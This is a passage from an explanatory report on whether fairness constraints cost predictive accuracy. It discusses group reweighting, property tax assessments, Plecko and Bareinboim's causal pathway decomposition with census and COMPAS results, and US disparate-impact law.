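error of the fair model − error of the ordinary model = excess error of the fair model + price of fairness − excess error of the ordinary model.

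The first excess is measured against the best possible fair model and the second against the best possible unconstrained model, both for the population of interest. If the ordinary model's excess is large enough, the difference is negative and fairness seems not to reduce accuracy. When the same model is best for both groups, the group shares don't affect the ordinary model in this way.

The obvious remedy is to weight the training data to match the population. With few minority records, however, this gives each one a large influence and makes the model unstable. Let p_train and p_pop be the minority's shares of the training data and of the population. Asiaee and Aryan derive an upper bound on the error and show that the minority weight that minimizes it lies between the two shares:

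w = (1 − γ) p_pop + γ p_train.

The fraction γ falls towards zero as both groups grow, and users can choose it by cross-validation. In a simulation with 2,000 records, where the minority made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the population, the best weight was about 30%. That weight gave a cross-entropy of 0.542, compared with 0.551 without reweighting and 0.556 with full reweighting. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.04.

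A test on the Adult data shows how a false gain could arise. Women made up 5% of 1,000 training records and half of the test data.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% |
| Training with a parity penalty | 76.2% |
| Reweighted training without a penalty | 77.5% |

Accuracy with the parity penalty seems to be 1.4 points higher than with ordinary training, but it is 1.3 points lower than with the reweighted model.

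The numbers are hard to trust, though. With equal numbers of men and women in the test data, always predicting "no" would be about 79% accurate, better than all three models. In another experiment in the same paper, women made up only 1% of 1,000 training records, and ordinary training still reached 82.3% accuracy. These problems don't affect the identity, but they make the test weak evidence that the effect is common.

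With larger training samples, Asiaee and Aryan put the true loss of accuracy from parity on Adult at 4.6 points, from 83.1% for the reweighted model to 78.5% with a parity penalty. The second figure is again about the accuracy of always predicting "no", so the penalty probably produced a model that selects almost nobody. If so, the 4.6 points are the accuracy lost by giving up prediction, and a better method could achieve parity with a smaller loss. On COMPAS, where constant predictions are much less accurate, parity lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, from 66.6% to 62.1%.

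If the data has the wrong proportions of each group, it can distort both the baseline error and the amount of error that fairness adds. In the earlier example with uniform probabilities, exact parity added 1.25 points of error when the groups were equal in size, but 0.45 points when one group made up a tenth of the population.

### Missing features and property taxes

The features can also contain too little information to distinguish people who differ. US property taxes provide a large test of what happens when the features improve. Local assessors estimate the market value of each home, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate.

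Suppose two houses look the same in the assessor's files, but one would sell for $100,000 and the other for $300,000. Assessing both at $200,000 doubles the first owner's tax bill and cuts the second owner's by a third. This makes the tax regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of the value of cheaper homes. Using any feature that distinguishes the two houses, such as their condition or neighbourhood, makes the assessments both more accurate and less regressive.

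Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, but tended to be less regressive in counties where they were more accurate. They then ran two experiments in which they trained models on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year.

The first compared linear models that used three property features with models that used up to 12 more. The second added neighbourhood census data, such as education and income, to models based on the county's existing assessments. It left out 17 states that cap yearly increases in assessed value.

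| Information added | Counties tested | Significant changes in accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved and the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More property features | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Better data did not significantly change both accuracy and fairness in most of the tested counties, but where it helped, it almost always improved the two together.

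The definition of fairness goes far to explain this. One of the study's measures, the log coefficient, is the slope from a regression of the log of the assessment ratio (assessed value divided by sale price) on the log of the sale price. A negative slope means that the tax is regressive. If Y is the log sale price and f the log assessment, the slope is

Cov(f − Y, Y) / Var(Y) = Cov(f, Y) / Var(Y) − 1.

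For the best prediction f = E[Y | X], Cov(f, Y) equals Var(f), so the slope is minus the share of variance that the features do not explain. Features that explain 80% of the variance give a slope of −0.2, and features that explain 90% give −0.1. Under this measure, adding useful features to an optimal model must improve both accuracy and fairness. Actual models only approximate the best prediction, and the main results use other measures, so the agreement in the table could have been weaker.

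Correcting only some errors can raise accuracy while reducing fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the most expensive fifth appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners in the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct assessments that were too high, mostly on expensive homes, and leave similar errors on cheap homes in place, so assessments become more accurate overall but also more regressive.

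The study provides less evidence about fairness between racial groups. Using census data, Smith and colleagues found that assessed values fell on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black, and that percentage errors shrank slightly more there than elsewhere. But they had no data on individual owners' race, and they warn that the neighbourhood averages could reflect changes for other residents. They also limit their claim to improvements over current practice, so a county whose model already made the best use of its data might face a trade-off.

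Demographic parity behaves differently from regressivity, since better features can increase the error that parity adds, as the section on yes-or-no decisions showed.

### The causal argument that fairness always costs accuracy

Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) argue in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* that, from a causal viewpoint, fairness and utility are always in a trade-off. They reject the claim that the conflict can disappear, and name a work by Dutta and colleagues among those they refute.

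Their model divides the association between A and Y into three pathways. The direct effect runs straight from A to Y. The indirect effect runs through mediators (W) that A influences, such as education or working hours. The spurious effect comes from confounders (Z), such as age, that are associated with A but not caused by it. A predictor is fair along a pathway if A has no effect on the predictions through it. Along every other pathway, the effect on the predictions must equal the effect on Y.

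Let f_S be the most accurate predictor that is fair along every pathway in a set S. The path-specific excess loss is the extra error from enlarging the set to S′:

PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(f_S′, Y)] − E[L(f_S, Y)],

where L is any loss, such as squared error. Going from no removed pathways to all three gives the total excess loss. The losses from removing one pathway at a time add up to this total, but each one depends on the order of removal. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore average over all six orders, which gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint cost.

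The causal fairness–utility ratio is the average change in the gap between the groups' mean predictions, divided by the average excess loss. It measures how much the gap shrinks per unit of added error.

A linear example shows the calculation. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, W = A + noise, and Y = A + W + more noise, with a variance of 1 for each noise term. There are no confounders. (The paper's general formulas for this example omit the constant term from the predictors and miscalculate one product, so they give different values.)

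| Requirement | Mean squared error | Gap in mean predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| No direct effect | 1.25 | 1 |
| No indirect effect | 2.25 | 1 |
| Neither effect | 3 | 0 |
| Demographic parity only | 2 | 0 |

Removing the direct effect increases the loss by 0.25 if it is removed first and by 0.75 if it is removed second, an average of 0.5. Removing the indirect effect increases the loss by an average of 1.5. Each removal narrows the gap by 1, so the ratio of gap reduction to added loss is 2 for the direct effect and 0.67 for the indirect effect.

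Removing both the direct and indirect effects of A loses twice as much accuracy as imposing demographic parity. A linear predictor without an indirect effect cannot use W, so it also loses the variation in W within each group, which A did not cause. The parity predictor keeps that variation because it uses W − A, and its direct and indirect effects cancel.

### Salaries in census data

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to 2018 US census data on government employees. The target Y is the log of yearly salary, and the sensitive attribute A is sex. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are family status, education and information about the job. The loss is the root mean squared error. There are four cases for removing each pathway, depending on which others have already been removed, and the table gives the range over these cases.

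| Pathway removed | Increase in error | Change in the gap between men's and women's mean predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.01 to 0.02 | closes by 0.20 |
| Indirect | 0.06 to 0.07 | closes by 0.14 to 0.15 |
| Spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | widens by 0.06 to 0.07 |

Removing the indirect pathway adds the most error, since education and job information help to predict everyone's salary. Removing the direct pathway closes the gap the most and adds almost no error.

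On COMPAS, with race as A, removing the indirect pathway through juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the charge again lowered the AUC the most, by about 0.12, and reduced the gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious pathway through sex and age lowered the AUC by about 0.06 and the gap by 3 points. The direct effect was negligible.

These results do not support the word "always"; "almost always", the wording in the paper's conclusion, fits them better. The paper's decomposition theorem holds whatever the sign of each term, so it does not prove that every removal increases the error. Some measured values are zero or negative, which can reflect imperfect training. Such values can also occur with perfect training, because a predictor that is fair along one pathway has to reproduce the effects along the others, and dropping that requirement may reduce the error. Even where the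 error did rise, the increase could be small, as when the direct effect was removed from the salary predictions.

### Why both sides can be right

If the distribution and the set of inputs are fixed and the baseline is the most accurate rule, adding a fairness constraint cannot reduce the error. Research on biased labels, sampling and missing features does not contradict this, because each line of work changes one of these conditions.

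Plecko and Bareinboim measure error against Y, while Wick and colleagues measure it against T. In the hiring example, the same rule is 3 points worse by the first measure and 15 points better by the second. The COMPAS result has the same ambiguity. If the police arrest people from one group more readily for the same behaviour, prior arrests help to predict new arrests partly because both reflect this practice. Some of the 0.12 loss in AUC would then be a loss in predicting arrests rather than crime, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the records.

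Smith and colleagues change the inputs and compare the result with existing assessments, which are far from optimal. Asiaee and Aryan measure error on a different population. The trade-off also depends on the fairness criterion. Plecko and Bareinboim observe that papers reporting small or no trade-offs often use equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies, so the loss of accuracy can be negligible when prediction is good. Removing causal pathways is more demanding and can reduce accuracy more than even demographic parity does.

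### Business necessity in US law

Plecko and Bareinboim add that a predictor may not have to remove every pathway, because US employment law can permit a feature associated with the sensitive attribute as a business necessity. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, a plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity. On the trade-off curve, such an alternative is a rule with a smaller gap at the same accuracy. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) gave the Justice Department's view that employers need only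 show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and called the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the opinion does not change the statute. Former agency leaders quoted in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* warn that employers who rely on the opinion may still face private lawsuits and state enforcement. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule but was aiming for final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.
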